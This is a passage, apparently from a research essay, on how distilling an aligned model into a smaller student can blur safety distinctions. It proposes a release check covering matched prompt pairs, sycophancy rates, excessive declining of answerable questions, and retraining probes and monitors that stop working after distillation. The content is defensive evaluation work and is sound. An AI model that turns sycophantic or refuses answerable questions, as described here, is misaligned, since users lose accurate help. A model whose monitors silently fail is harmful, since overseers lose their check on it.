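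### From small networks to frontier students

A student distilled from an aligned frontier model may merge safety concepts that its teacher kept apart. The student has less capacity, so it drops distinctions that matter little to its average loss, likely including those between correlated concepts. Safety concepts are correlated, and the distinctions between them matter mainly in rare cases. Training the student to imitate its teacher does not protect those distinctions.

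The claim about room is the hardest to extend from small networks to frontier models. OLMo-2 7B is 32 times as wide as the narrowest Pythia student, and even in that student broad concepts such as legal and medical text survived. A frontier company's student may therefore have plenty of room for the concepts that matter to safety. But the Pythia probes tested only broad concepts, and recognizing that a question is about medicine is much easier than recognizing whether the person asking means harm. A frontier teacher probably also has many more features to pass on.

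The claim about average loss is stronger. Suppose that 1% of training prompts are borderline, that each answer has 300 tokens, and that a student without the distinction loses an extra 3 nats on each of the first five. Its average loss rises by

$$0.01 \times \frac{5 \times 3}{300} = 0.0005 \text{ nats per token}$$

These figures are invented, but an increase this small would be easy to miss in training. An ordinary training mixture therefore puts the distinction at risk. A developer can protect it by adding borderline prompts or giving more weight to the first few tokens, either of which makes the increase larger.

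Whether imitating the teacher preserves the distinction depends on the training method. Students that copied a teacher's text became less safe in some experiments, while students trained on-policy, on text they generated themselves, became safer. A company can also repeat its safety training after distillation, which would restore some of what the student lost. The losses observed so far can't be attributed to the students' small size, because the students were small before the experiments began and the researchers did not vary their width.

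A direct test would distill one aligned teacher into students of several widths, including the teacher's own, and compare them with the teacher and with matching controls at each width. If the narrower students had lower $d'$ on matched prompts, and a probe retrained on them could no longer separate the two kinds of request, compression would be the likely cause.

### A release check

A company can test a particular student without waiting for that experiment.

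1. Write about 1,000 matched pairs for each distinction, keeping the subject and wording of each pair as similar as possible. Pair a question about stopping a Python program with a request to harm someone's pet python, a user's correct sum with a wrong one, and a medical question that needs a warning with a request to poison someone. Keep the pairs out of the training data.

2. Run the teacher and the student on every pair, in the format that customers will use. Include other formats and several languages, because safety can change with both. Add a version of the student trained on the same prompts without the teacher.

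3. Report both error rates for each distinction, along with $d'$. For sycophancy, the two rates are how often the model agrees with right and wrong users. For caution, check separately whether the model gives a useful answer and whether it includes the warning.

4. Run the teacher a second time with different random sampling. Among the pairs that the teacher got right the first time, calculate

$$\text{excess failures} = P(\text{student wrong}) - P(\text{teacher wrong on the second run})$$

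A positive figure, beyond sampling error, means that the student fails where the teacher is reliable.

5. Give the student some questions that always have an answer, with and without an option to decline. If it chooses that option much more often than the teacher, it has learned to avoid answering.

6. Train new probes and monitors on the student's own activations, and test them on matched pairs that they have not seen. A teacher's probe usually won't fit a student of a different width. Even at the same width it may point the wrong way, as the refusal directions in Gemma and Qwen did after distillation. If the new probe fails on the pairs but a similar probe works in the teacher, the student may have merged the two concepts, and the company should inspect other layers before relying on any monitor.

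7. Test the teacher and the student for unwanted traits that have nothing to do with the training data. Filtering the data doesn't reliably remove them, and if the teacher has such a trait, the company should correct the teacher and distill again.
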